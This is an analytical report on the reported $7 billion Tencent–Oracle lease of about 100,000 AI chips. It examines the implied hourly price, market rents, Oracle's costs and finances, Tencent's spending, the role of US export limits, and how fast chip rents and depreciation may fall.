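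Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, so its hourly rate per chip depends on how many chips it gets. Fortune (2026) reported roughly 325,000 in July, which gives $5.27, while Constellation Research's count of just over 222,000 gives $7.71. Anthropic was therefore paying at least three times Tencent's rate, even though it was renting on a huge scale and some of its chips were older H200s.

### Which chips would $70,000 pay for?

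How Tencent's price compares with the market rate depends heavily on the chip and the month. Most of the market prices below are for much shorter rentals, so some discount is expected for Tencent's longer lease.

| Chip | Comparison | Price | Tencent's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contract, January 2026 | $1.78 | 10% |
| H100 | One-year contract, April 2026 | $2.40 | 33% |
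| H200 | Ornn index, early March | about $2.03 | 21% |
| H200 | Ornn index, late April | $3.15 | 49% |
| B200 | Ornn index, early March | $2.31 | 31% |
| B200 | Ornn index, late April | $4.95 | 68% |
| B200 | Tencent's three-year Datasection contract | $3.09 | 48% |

The early March figure for the H200 assumes that the 28-cent gap Tunguz reported between it and the B200 dates from then.

At the start of the year, $1.60 was an ordinary price for an H100. SemiAnalysis's range for one-year contracts was $1.50 to $2.05 in January, but the February range started at $1.80. In early March, a B200 would have needed a 31% discount to reach $1.60, which doesn't seem absurd for a huge five-year order. By late April, no ordinary discount would have brought a B200 down to that price.

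Market rents show what Oracle could have charged. Its costs provide another check on the price, because a provider is unlikely to sign a five-year lease that loses money.

Several sources put the price of a Blackwell GPU, including its share of the server, between $50,000 and $55,000. Datasection paid $54,400 for each B200 and $52,100 for each B300, and Morgan Stanley's estimate for a GB300 rack comes to about $55,000 per GPU. Oracle's price per GPU is less certain. Notebookcheck's *Oracle signs $40 billion deal for 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips* describes the chips as "super-chips" at about $100,000 each. A GB200 superchip contains two GPUs, so the price would be about $50,000 per GPU. But if the 400,000 are single GPUs, Oracle paid about $100,000 for each, and a $70,000 lease wouldn't cover the hardware.

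The table below assumes prices of $55,000 for a Blackwell, $35,000 for an H100 or H200, and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. It also assumes that the building and its electrical equipment cost $11 per watt, which is Nishball and colleagues' estimate for a GB300 data centre minus the cost of the racks. If a building lasts 15 years, a five-year lease should pay for a third of it.

| Cost per chip over five years | H100 or H200 | Blackwell |
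|---|---|---|
| Chip and its share of the server | $35,000 | $55,000 |
| Electricity | $6,100 | $9,100 |
| A third of the building | $5,100 | $7,600 |
| Total | $46,200 | $71,700 |
| Left from Tencent's $70,000 | $23,800 | –$1,700 |

With H100s or H200s, Oracle would keep 34% of the rent before paying for interest, staff and repairs. In a June post about its results, Oracle repeated that it expects margins of 30% to 40% in its cloud infrastructure business. The 34% falls within that range partly by luck, since the $35,000 figure is a guess. At $45,000, the margin would be about 20%.

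With Blackwells, Oracle would lose a little even before paying interest. Interest at 8% on the hardware costs not covered by Tencent's prepayment would add about $7,000 per chip to the loss. Oracle could still make a profit if the chips were worth more than about $9,000 each in 2031, which is possible. But it would be tying up 100,000 of the world's most sought-after chips for five years in the hope of that profit.

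This price is too low for Vera Rubin, since a rack costs more than $100,000 per GPU. Oracle also had not yet delivered its first Vera Rubin systems in September.

The A100 is cheap enough, but Oracle probably didn't have that many available. In the quarter to May, contracts on 35,000 of its GPUs came up for renewal, and existing customers kept 92% of them, leaving about 2,800 worldwide for anyone else. So Tencent's chips were almost certainly new installations. That also makes H200s more likely than H100s, because Nvidia was still shipping H200s to Chinese buyers in 2026.

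The chips could be AMD's, but nobody can check this against public prices. SemiAnalysis tracks rents for the MI300, MI325 and MI355 but doesn't publish them. An AMD chip would probably rent for less than an Nvidia chip of the same age, because most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips first. For the same reason, Tencent would have had to do more work before training Hunyuan on AMD chips.

### The explanations with the most support

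The best-supported explanation for the low price is a discount for a long commitment. The SemiAnalysis survey shows this discount directly, and the discount is large enough to explain most of the gap if the price dates from January. Sun, relaying an October 2025 report by The Information, also wrote that Oracle and other cloud providers had offered big discounts on chip rentals to win very large deals.

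It is less certain that Tencent got a discount for volume. Google and Anthropic rented more chips than Tencent and paid much more for each. Tencent's chips were also spread over several data centres, which would lower the price regardless of volume, because five clusters of 20,000 chips are worth less than one cluster of 100,000 for training one very large model.

Another possible explanation is that the chips are older. The evidence for this comes from cost estimates, not statements by anyone involved, but several separate comparisons agree. Datasection's yearly rent was about half of what it paid for the hardware. At the same ratio, Tencent's $14,000 a year would suggest a chip costing $28,000. A longer lease justifies a lower ratio, so the chip could have cost a good deal more, but that estimate would have to double to match the cost of a Blackwell.

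An early signing date would explain why Tencent got a discount that providers had mostly stopped offering by March. Second-hand reports suggest that Tencent made a prepayment between April and June. Customers usually prepay soon after signing, so a January signing is somewhat less likely. But the two sides may have agreed on the price well before they signed, since a $7 billion contract can take months to negotiate.

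These three explanations probably worked together. Oracle's price would not have been unusually generous for H200s on terms agreed in January or February, but it would have been very generous for Blackwell chips on terms agreed in May.

Location may also have lowered the price. In August, AWS charged about 9% less for reserved H100s outside the United States than inside it. Oracle's chips in South-East Asia may have had fewer possible tenants, since many of the customers there were Chinese. There was also a risk that Washington would stop the lease, and Tencent would have wanted a lower price in return for accepting it. But Tencent agreed to pay $3 an hour under Datasection's contracts, even though they let Datasection cancel if the rules tightened, so this risk probably didn't lower the price much.

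### Did Oracle need the money?

Oracle was spending far more than it earned. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Oracle's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $24.7 billion, after being close to zero three quarters earlier. Oracle (2026) reported minus $23.7 billion for the fiscal year to 31 May. During that year the company raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion by issuing shares, and its capital spending rose 162% to $55.7 billion.

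Upfront cash was therefore valuable to Oracle, which had begun asking large customers for it. By June it had $75 billion in AI contracts where the customer either prepaid for the GPUs or supplied them. In the next quarter, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Oracle spent $28.45 billion on equipment and buildings, or $17.97 billion after subtracting customers' prepayments. Patrizio describes Tencent's $2.1 billion as a substantial source of funding for the data centres. At $35,000 per chip, it would have covered 60% of the cost of the chips.

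But the need for cash explains very little of the price. At $2.80 an hour, the same chips would have brought in about $5.3 billion more over five years. Giving that up to receive $2.1 billion early would be equivalent to borrowing at nearly 70% a year. At 8% interest, the prepayment was worth about 10 cents per GPU-hour to Oracle. Even a company that badly needs money has little reason to pay 70% while it can sell shares. Oracle (2026) announced in September that it had sold $20 billion worth of shares between June and August.

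The lease was also small for Oracle. At the end of August, Oracle's customers had committed to $664 billion of future payments, and the lease's $7 billion is about 1% of that. Dina noted that Oracle's shares barely moved when the Financial Times reported the deal, although they had fallen 29.5% since January.

The most alarming figures date from after the lease was signed. Credit default swaps insure investors against a company failing to repay its debts. In October, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that investors were buying them to cover Oracle and CoreWeave. On 8 October, five years of cover on Oracle's debt cost a record 2.61% of the insured amount per year (Newtalk, 2026). That price implies roughly a 20% chance of default within five years, though it also includes a reward for taking the risk and rises when many investors want cover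 at once.

By 1 December, the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default was 3.71%. 中财网's *Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位* (2026) put the company's total debt at $125.3 billion, with another $288 billion committed to data-centre leases that had yet to begin, and its shares were down 47% for the year. Three days later, the insurance cost 3.85% and Oracle's 2031 bonds were yielding 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*. S&P Global rated the debt one notch above junk. Oracle's finances would better explain the low price if it had been negotiating in December. In March, Fortune reported that Oracle's shares had jumped nearly 10% after its results, despite the cash it was spending.

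Oracle was also more optimistic about its finances than the bond market. At its investor day on 28 October, it said free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion the year after. According to 财联社's *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), Oracle also promised to raise no more than $20 billion of extra finance through fiscal 2030, half from shares and half from debt. The shares rose 10.7% that day, but their later falls suggest investors didn't stay convinced.

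Oracle's own figures are direct evidence that it had no trouble finding customers. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said that 97.9% of its GPUs were in use in the quarter to August, according to Constellation Research. GPUs that came up for renewal went for 20% more than before, and most of them were at least four years old. Oracle has an incentive to publicise such figures, but it gave them on an earnings call, where false statements would carry legal risk. It also said that prepaid contracts had the same margins as its others. If that is true of Tencent's contract, it would rule out a special discount for paying in advance.

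A low price might still have been normal for Oracle. According to the internal documents in the October 2025 report, Oracle made about $900 million in revenue from renting out Nvidia servers in the quarter to August 2025, and $125 million in gross profit, a margin of 14%. The margin had averaged about 16% over the previous year. Oracle lost nearly $100 million on Blackwell chips that quarter, while its older chips helped its margins. DIGITIMES reported that an Oracle spokesperson declined to comment. Analysts at Guggenheim expected the long-term margin to stay above 25%.

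Those losses make a cheap Blackwell lease a little more believable. However, Oracle had only just started installing Blackwells in 2025, and new data centres cost money before customers begin paying. Oracle could accept a loss in the first months much more easily than a five-year contract with no profit.

Oracle may have accepted a slightly lower price to make its AI cloud business less dependent on a few customers. The five largest customers made up 80% of that business in 2025, according to Sun, and Oracle was about to depend even more on OpenAI. Tencent was a large, profitable customer outside that group. No source says that this influenced the negotiations.

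### Errors, and charges outside the $7 billion

The reported figures are unconfirmed, as Holloway (2026) stressed in *Tencent's $7bn Oracle chip lease*, so they could be wrong. Rounding is a smaller concern. If "about 100,000" means anything from 95,000 to 105,000 chips, and "about $7 billion" means anything from $6.5 billion to $7.5 billion, the price is still between $1.41 and $1.80.

A mistake about what the numbers describe could matter much more. The $7 billion might be a minimum commitment or a first stage, with 100,000 chips as the eventual total. Or someone might have counted pieces of silicon instead of finished GPUs. Each Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces joined together, so 100,000 pieces would make only 50,000 GPUs. The price would then be $3.20 an hour per GPU, very close to what Tencent agreed to pay Datasection. There is no evidence of either mistake, but if a later report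 shows that the chips were Blackwells, an error of this kind would be the first thing to check for.

The idea that the price left out major services has the least support. Some of Oracle's customers supply their own GPUs and pay Oracle only to house and run them, but $70,000 per chip would be a very high price for that. Tencent was also unlikely to choose this arrangement, because it would have had to buy the restricted chips itself, which the lease was meant to avoid.

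Oracle might more plausibly bill separately for smaller items such as storage, technical support or electricity. On the assumptions above, electricity would add only 14 cents an hour for an H200 and 21 cents for a Blackwell. Storage for training data could add more, but it would have to cost over a dollar per GPU-hour to bring the total up to $2.80.

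## What does the lease show about demand for compute?

The lease is good evidence that Tencent wanted far more advanced computing power than it could get in China. It is weak evidence that Tencent would pay high prices, because about $1.60 an hour was not high. It is also a poor guide to worldwide demand, since Tencent was renting abroad in large part because of export limits.

Tencent's accounts are better evidence about demand for compute than the lease is. In the six months after the end of March 2026, the company went from having 147 billion yuan more cash than debt to having 14 billion yuan more debt than cash.

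### Tencent's spending

Tencent's second-quarter *Announcement of the Results* (2026) gives capital spending of 52.8 billion yuan, 176% more than a year earlier. Free cash flow was minus 13.8 billion yuan, the first negative figure in more than a decade, according to Dina. The third quarter was more extreme. The table combines Tencent's third-quarter announcement with cash flow figures from its second-quarter press release (2026) and from *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026), an article on the results by the Chinese technology site 智东西.

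| Billions of yuan, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 31.9 | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Free cash flow | | –13.8 | –69.1 |
| Free cash flow without compute prepayments | | 37.6 | 16.9 |
| Compute prepayments (the difference) | | 51.4 | 86.0 |
| Cash minus debt at the end of the quarter | 146.9 | 58.2 | –13.7 |

ChinaTechNews' *Tencent Secures $7 Billion Oracle Cloud Deal to Access AI Chips* (2026) attributes the second-quarter capital spending mainly to advance payments for computing. That looks like a mix-up, because Tencent counts those prepayments in its operating cash flow, separately from the 59.3 billion yuan it paid for capital spending that quarter. Together they come to about 111 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reports third-quarter capital payments of 65.1 billion yuan,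 or about 151 billion with prepayments. So Tencent paid out roughly 262 billion yuan ($39 billion) in six months. Some of it went on things like land and offices, but most was probably for AI.

The Oracle lease is small by comparison. Tencent was to pay $7 billion over five years, or about 47 billion yuan at 6.7 yuan to the dollar, which is less than its capital spending in the second quarter alone. The 30% due upfront is about 14 billion yuan, a tenth of Tencent's compute prepayments in the two quarters. The rest is less than 7 billion yuan a year, under 1% of Tencent's revenue.

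Still, if Tencent paid Oracle the full 14 billion yuan between April and June, as second-hand reports suggest, the payment was enough to turn the quarter's free cash flow negative. Without it, free cash flow would have been just above zero.

Tencent's capital spending in the third quarter was more than six times its level a year earlier, but spending in that earlier quarter was unusually low. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*, from November 2025, reported that Tencent's spending had fallen 24% to 13 billion yuan and that chip supply was limiting growth in mainland China. Tencent may have wanted to spend much more in 2025 but had nothing suitable to buy. Equipment also cost more in 2026, so the computing power Tencent bought grew more slowly than its spending.

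The fall in net cash also overstates the spending on AI, at least in the second quarter. Net cash fell by 88.7 billion yuan while free cash flow was minus 13.8 billion, so most of the fall must have had other causes, presumably including dividends and investments. In the third quarter the two nearly matched, with net cash falling by 71.9 billion yuan and free cash flow at minus 69.1 billion. Without the compute prepayments, free cash flow would have been positive.

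### What the chips were for

The executives described a general plan to train larger Hunyuan models first, then run them, and perhaps later rent out some capacity. None of them named Oracle.

Tencent's press release gives a broader list of purposes for the prepayments: improving Hunyuan (which Tencent now shortens to Hy), running its WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy products, adding AI to WeChat, developing AI across its other services, and meeting "growing external demand" for its cloud. So by June, Tencent was already prepaying partly to serve outside customers.

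WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work, is the largest of these products by use. By early November it had more than 10 million daily users and was processing over 100 trillion tokens a day. At the fastest rate in the B300 tests that Nishball and colleagues cited, that would take about 83,000 chips running around the clock. The real number is probably far lower, because most of an agent's tokens are repeats. But a company with this much traffic could plausibly use 100,000 chips.

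WorkBuddy's income is less impressive. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on Tencent's November earnings call, reports that the product's annualised revenue had passed $500 million. Tencent calculated this from a single week, around the launch of its Hy4 model and the end of a free offer, so it may overstate WorkBuddy's usual revenue. The figure is also gross, and Tencent has to pass some of it on to the makers of other models that WorkBuddy uses. The Oracle lease alone would have cost $1.4 billion a year.

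Tencent's new AI products reduced its adjusted operating profit by 15.2 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) in the third quarter, up from 10.5 billion yuan in the second. The third-quarter reduction was larger than the upfront payment to Oracle. Tencent was renting chips for a business it expected to build, and was prepared to lose a lot of money doing so.

The best check on the executives' account came in November, when Washington restricted overseas rentals. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors the company's next model would probably take longer to train. According to 卫夕指北, Lau expected no immediate effect on cloud revenue or on inference, the work of running finished models. If Tencent had rented most of its overseas chips to sublet them, the loss should have appeared first in cloud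 revenue. Lau was discussing the rule's effect on all overseas computing, not the Oracle lease specifically, and a foreign government's rule is a convenient excuse for a late model. But companies have reason to avoid telling investors about delays, and his remark is consistent with what executives had said before the rule existed.

### The option to rent the chips out

In slides for investors in August, Tencent (2026) said its AI spending had "clear downside protection" because it could rent the infrastructure to other companies at attractive prices. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, went further, saying that renting out all of Tencent's computing capacity would bring a "decent return in an immediate timeframe", according to The Next Web's *Tencent's AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*. Tencent was building its own models because it expected to earn more that way in the long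 run. Lau was more cautious, saying the worst case was renting the capacity out at cost.

This weakens the lease as evidence of Tencent's own needs. If the chips were H100s and Tencent could sublet them at $2.74 an hour, the price of completed rentals in October, it would recover the $1.60 an hour it pays by renting them out 58% of the time, before the cost of finding and supporting customers. At the April contract price of $2.40, it would need to rent them out 67% of the time. If Oracle allowed subletting, which is unknown, a company with no AI models might have signed the lease on those terms.

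The option to sublet weakens the lease as evidence of Tencent's own demand much more than as evidence that somebody would use 100,000 chips. Tencent could expect to recover its costs by subletting only if other companies wanted the chips.

Tencent was already renting out chips. It said in its third-quarter announcement that it had given more of its computing power to GPU rental and to selling access to models, which had helped cloud revenue grow faster. 智东西 reports that revenue from renting GPUs rose more than 30% from a year earlier. Giving customers more chips would be odd if Tencent's own teams needed every one. Tencent hasn't explained the choice, but those chips may have been in China and no use for training a large model, or Tencent may not have wanted to lose cloud customers to Alibaba.

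The option to sublet also protects Tencent less than the slides imply. Tencent would most want to sublet if its AI products failed to attract enough users, and its rivals might well be having the same trouble then. If so, they would also be offering spare chips, and rents would be low. Tencent's management must have known this, so the option probably explains some of its willingness to sign, but not a five-year commitment by itself.

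### What a purchase can prove

A company that freely buys something must expect it to be worth at least the price. The company may think it is worth much more, but the purchase alone can't show how much more.

Even with that minimum, the lease doesn't show how many of the chips Tencent would still rent at a higher price. Suppose Tencent valued 20,000 of the chips at $6 an hour because it needed them for its main training run, another 40,000 at $3 and the last 40,000 at $1.70. It would rent all 100,000 at $1.60 an hour, but only 60,000 at $2.80. Another company that valued every chip at $5 would sign the same lease at $1.60 and would still rent all 100,000 at $2.80.

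If Oracle offered the low price only for the whole order, the lease proves even less. Tencent might have valued the last 20,000 chips at only $1 an hour each and still taken them to get a discount on the rest. The lease would then show only that the chips were worth an average of at least $1.60 an hour to Tencent.

The lease is not evidence that Tencent accepted rising prices. Tencent's contracts with Datasection are better evidence, since it agreed in 2025 to pay about $3 an hour each for up to 15,000 Blackwells. They don't show that it would have paid that rate for 100,000 Blackwells or for older chips.

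The other terms of the Oracle lease are better evidence of demand than the price. The quantity was about ten times the number of H200s that Tencent had received in China by the summer. Tencent also committed for five years, although it could have tried to rent for one year and see how its products sold. But a long term is weaker evidence of demand when the price is low, because a tenant with a cheap fixed rate has good reason to keep it for as long as possible while rents are rising.

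The upfront payment is stronger evidence of a real need, because Tencent could lose money on it if its plans changed. At 30%, it was somewhat more than the 20% to 25% that SemiAnalysis found other customers paying in the spring. How much Tencent risked depends on whether it could get the money back. 卫夕指北 reports that Tencent was getting out of some prepaid computing contracts after the November rule, and according to Yicai Global, Mitchell told investors that the flow of prepayments might reverse in some quarters. That would fit with refunds, but neither account mentions Oracle. If the contract guaranteed a refund whenever the US government intervened, Tencent took less risk than the $2.1 billion payment suggests.

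### Tencent's alternatives

A lease is stronger evidence of demand if the customer had alternatives and still chose to pay. Tencent's alternatives were all limited in some way.

In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge each application separately. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include certifying that there is enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on who will use the chips. Washington had cleared some Chinese companies to buy 100,000 H200s, but Beijing held most of them back. The Oracle lease was for about the same number of chips. This may be a coincidence, or Tencent may have leased them to replace chips it had hoped to install at home. Chan reports that Nvidia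 had stopped shipping H200s to China by mid-November. According to Stan, Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had also placed large orders for other Nvidia chips that they were still allowed to buy.

Tencent could have built its own data centre in Malaysia, but filling it with Nvidia's best chips would have been harder. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even for use in other countries. Renting the same chips from Oracle required no such licence until November.

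Huawei is the best-known Chinese maker of AI chips. Tencent has invested in a smaller one, Enflame, and Alibaba designs its own chips. Mitchell said in November that domestic chips could already run efficient models such as Tencent's Hy4 flash well, and that they were producing far more tokens than Tencent had expected a year earlier. For training, however, Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on the most advanced Nvidia chips, James Chai, a researcher at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, told Chan. Lau expects all these companies to rely on domestic chips eventually. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) summarises him as saying that the American curbs will slow Chinese AI until domestic supply catches up.

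Tencent's need for foreign chips was greatest at the start of the five-year lease, when it planned to train models on them. In later years it planned to use them to run models, which Chinese chips can increasingly do, or to rent them out. The lease is therefore better evidence of a pressing need in 2026 and 2027 than of a need for Nvidia's chips in 2031.

Datasection was another foreign company renting out chips, but it had far fewer than Oracle and charged nearly twice as much for each. The November rule then blocked most large rentals. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes an exemption for the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. Tencent may still be able to use foreign chips to choose which adverts and videos people see, but that wouldn't help it train Hunyuan.

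### Export limits or worldwide demand?

Without restrictions from Washington and Beijing, Tencent would probably have bought most of its chips and installed them in China. Because of the restrictions, it rented chips in South-East Asia instead. Anyone who looks only at the rental market would see a large new customer and could mistake this change of location for an increase in demand.

Chan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. It made the forecast before the November rule. A share that large would be hard to explain if Chinese companies could simply import the chips.

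Export limits mostly determine where companies meet their need for computing rather than creating that need, and they probably reduced the total number of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies used. If Tencent had bought 100,000 chips for its own data centers, those chips would have been just as unavailable to everyone else. The lease may overstate demand for rented chips abroad and understate how many chips Chinese companies wanted overall.

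The limits could have inflated even the total, because a company that expects to lose access may sign for more than it needs while it still can. Mitchell called Tencent's payments in the second and third quarters abnormally high and linked them to securing long-term contracts, which would fit such a rush. But the prepayment is a reason to doubt this explanation. A lease gives little protection if a government stops the landlord from providing the service, as Tencent found out in November, so a customer that mainly feared a ban would have wanted to prepay as little as possible.

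Other Chinese companies were renting abroad. ByteDance, which had already used Oracle's chips in the United States, accounted for nearly 75% of the 2025 sales of Nscale, a British cloud company, according to Dina. ChinaTechNews says ByteDance and Alibaba have extensive data centres across South-East Asia. Alibaba said in November that the new American rule could affect some of its plans to expand abroad. Its capital spending had risen 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the July–September quarter, so Alibaba and Tencent together were spending almost $20 billion a quarter.

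These companies suggest that Tencent's desire for more compute wasn't peculiar to its management. But the same export limits applied to all of them, so comparing them can't show whether the limits or demand was the cause. Google and Anthropic are a better comparison because they are outside China and faced no such limits. Both rented more chips from SpaceX than Tencent did from Oracle, at several times the hourly price, so companies will lease on this scale even without an export ban.

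Prices inside China are also evidence of demand, because they reflect what customers would pay rather than what Tencent hoped they would. H100 rents there had risen 20% to 30% by the spring. In its second-quarter announcement, Tencent partly attributed its growing cloud revenue to "a more favourable pricing environment", alongside demand for AI and expansion abroad. For a seller, that means higher prices, or at least smaller discounts. Tencent didn't say how much prices had changed or which services had become more expensive.

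In its third-quarter announcement, Tencent mentioned demand and expansion abroad but not pricing, even though cloud revenue growth sped up to 35%. By then, added computing capacity may have mattered more than pricing. Tencent was also starting to charge for AI use that had been free, with the WorkBuddy offer ending on 15 November. Lau said that some users were spending as much as 40,000 yuan (about $6,000) a month on tokens. This is evidence that some customers pay well above the price of an ordinary software subscription, but a few heavy users don't show broad demand. Tencent also said that Hy4 flash had greatly reduced the cost of running its models, so the price of a given piece of AI work may well have been falling while the rent on a chip was rising.

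### How strong a signal is it?

The best argument that the lease reflects strong demand is that Tencent could have waited. According to Yicai Global, Lau expects equipment prices to fall substantially in 2028 and says that the efficiency of training and running models is doubling every year. A company that believes this has good reason to put off whatever spending it can, but Tencent went ahead. It had borrowed 380 billion yuan by the end of September, and 卫夕指北 reports that it cut its share buybacks to about HK$7 billion in the quarter. It evidently valued computing power in 2026 much more than the same amount two years later. Lau made these comments in November, and Tencent's forecast may have been different when it signed with Oracle, but the spending continued through the autumn.

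The best argument on the other side is that the lease was cheap and that Tencent had a use for the chips even if its own plans failed. The lease was also a single company's order, and its 100,000 chips are about 0.6% of the 16.3 million that JPMorgan expected manufacturers to ship in 2026. Stan describes Tencent as spending more to catch up with Chinese rivals. That kind of demand can be less durable than it looks, because companies that buy computing power in response to each other may also cut back together.

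For Tencent itself, the argument for strong demand is more convincing, mainly because of the prepayments and the delay to its next model. But it doesn't establish what Tencent or anyone else would have paid for 100,000 chips on the open market. The cancellation may eventually provide some evidence, because if Oracle rents the same chips to a customer that faces no export limits, the new price will be a better measure than Tencent's $1.60 of what they are worth to the rest of the market.

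## Could rental prices fall before the lease ends?

Rents for AI chips will probably fall before 2031, when Tencent's lease would have ended. They fell steeply from 2023 to 2025, and the long-term prices offered in mid-2026 suggest that providers expected another fall. But Tencent's rate of $1.60 an hour was low enough that the company would lose out only if rents fell quickly. If the chips were H100s and the market rate started at $2.80, renting year by year would have been cheaper only if rents fell by more than about 28% a year.

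Oracle has reportedly cancelled the lease, but the same calculation helps to show what Oracle gains or loses by getting the chips back.

### The fall from 2023 to 2025

SemiAnalysis's composite price for the H100 fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in November 2025, or about 34% a year. Prices for one-year contracts started much lower and fell by about 24% a year.

| Period | Composite | One-year contract (midpoint) |
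|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.98 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.80 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.00 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.70 |

Providers had plenty of chips in those years, and demand was only beginning to grow. SemiAnalysis describes several neoclouds competing for each customer. The neoclouds cared most about keeping their chips in use, since newer chips would soon make the old ones harder to rent.

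Most people in the industry expected Blackwell chips to push H100 rents down much further, because Blackwells do the same work for less money. By May 2026, SemiAnalysis put Blackwell's output at up to 30 times the tokens per second that the H100's generation had managed a year before, though better software accounts for some of the gain. Carmen Li, who runs Silicon Data, recalled in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people had asked her why anyone needed a price index if the price of compute would "keep going down forever".

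The composite had stopped falling by July 2025, when it was $2.79, and it was $2.80 in March 2026. The H100's rent levelled off while many people were still predicting a collapse, which hadn't come by the end of 2026.

### The break-even

Suppose Tencent could either pay $1.60 an hour for five years or rent the same H100s one year at a time, starting at $2.80. If each year's rent is a fraction *q* of the year before, one chip running for one hour in each of the five years costs:

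2.80 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴)

Under the lease, the same five hours cost 5 × $1.60 = $8.00. The two costs are equal when *q* is about 0.716, meaning that rental prices fall 28.4% a year.

| Year | Market rent | Lease | Lease is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.80 | $1.60 | $1.20 cheaper |
| 2 | $2.00 | $1.60 | $0.40 cheaper |
| 3 | $1.43 | $1.60 | $0.17 dearer |
| 4 | $1.03 | $1.60 | $0.57 dearer |
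| 5 | $0.73 | $1.60 | $0.87 dearer |

This assumes that rents change once a year and that a dollar in 2031 is worth as much as a dollar in 2026. Discounting later years would favour the lease, since Tencent saves money early and overpays late. But Tencent had to pay 30% upfront, which makes the lease less favourable. At 8% interest these two effects nearly cancel, and the break-even is still just under 28%.

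If rental prices fell as they did in 2023–2025, the lease would turn out to be slightly too expensive. If the composite fell by 34% a year from $2.80, renting year by year would cost an average of $1.44 an hour, and Tencent would have overpaid by about $700 million out of $7 billion. If one-year contract prices fell by 24% a year from their April 2026 midpoint of $2.40, the average would be $1.49, and Tencent would have overpaid by about $460 million.

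The starting price matters a great deal.

| Chip and starting rent | Yearly fall at which the lease breaks even |
|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract, January 2026 ($1.78) | 5% |
| H100, one-year contract, April 2026 ($2.40) | 20% |
| H100, the rate used in early coverage ($2.80) | 28% |
| H200, Ornn index, late April ($3.15) | 35% |
| B200, Ornn index, early March ($2.31) | 18% |
| B200, Ornn index, late April ($4.95) | 61% |

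With Blackwells at late-April prices, it is hard to imagine a fall large enough to make the lease a mistake. At the $9.07 that Ornn's index showed for a B200 in late November, one year's rent would cost more than the whole five-year lease. But at January's H100 prices, almost any decline would have made renting by the year cheaper than the lease. A Tencent executive who signed on those terms either disagreed with the common forecast or was paying for certainty.

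Renting by the year may not have been possible anyway. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) wrote in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* that they knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals in July, and that some of those wanted the full year's rent in advance. A customer that needed 100,000 chips would also have had to find them again every year, and perhaps move its work between data centres. Tencent was paying partly to avoid this.

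### How long do chips keep their value?

Companies that own AI chips face a similar question in their accounts. They spread a chip's cost over the years they expect to use it, which is called depreciation. Under the straight-line method, which charges the same amount each year, a $35,000 chip costs about $5,800 a year over six years or $11,700 a year over three. The company spends the same cash either way, but its early profits look much higher on the longer schedule.

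Many cloud companies spread the cost of AI chips over six years, and critics say that this is too long. *Depreciation*, a blog post from October 2025, compares AI chips with Bitcoin mining machines. It puts the economic life of those machines at 16 months, because newer ones did more work for the same electricity, although miners spread the cost over five years in their accounts. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), a follow-up on the same blog, credits The Economist with raising the issue for AI chips about a month earlier. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, the investor Michael Burry made a harsher version of the argument, expecting the chips to be hopelessly outdated within two or three years.

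Rents in 2026 were higher than critics had predicted. In October, a16z found that they were 9% to 143% above what a straight-line six-year depreciation schedule implies. Blockworks reports that after four years the H100 had kept nearly 80% of its 2022 value, while a six-year schedule would have left about a third.

a16z has an interest in this. It led the $33 million seed round of Ornn, whose data it used, as a16z crypto's *Investing in Ornn* says, and Ornn sells a product meant to replace straight-line schedules with market estimates of a chip's future value. That doesn't make the finding wrong, and other firms' prices rose too. The date of the comparison is a bigger problem, since rents were near their highest in October.

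Whether rents have fallen faster than a six-year schedule implies depends on the date, as SemiAnalysis's prices for one-year H100 contracts show. Starting from $2.98 in late 2023, the schedule implies a rent of about $1.98 in October 2025. The actual midpoint was $1.70, or 14% lower, so the critics were right at that point. By April 2026 the schedule implied $1.74, but the midpoint for the same chips had risen to $2.40, which is 38% higher than the schedule.

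The composite gives less support to six-year depreciation schedules. It fell by more than half in two years, while a six-year schedule reduces the value by only a third over the same period.

Blockworks also cites the analyst Azeem Azhar, who found that AI computing outside China brought in $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of recorded depreciation. This is weaker support than it looks because the $21 billion depends on the companies' own depreciation schedules. If the chips last half as long as those schedules assume, the cost is closer to $42 billion, which exceeds the revenue. Even on the companies' schedules, the remaining $4 billion has to pay for electricity, staff and interest.

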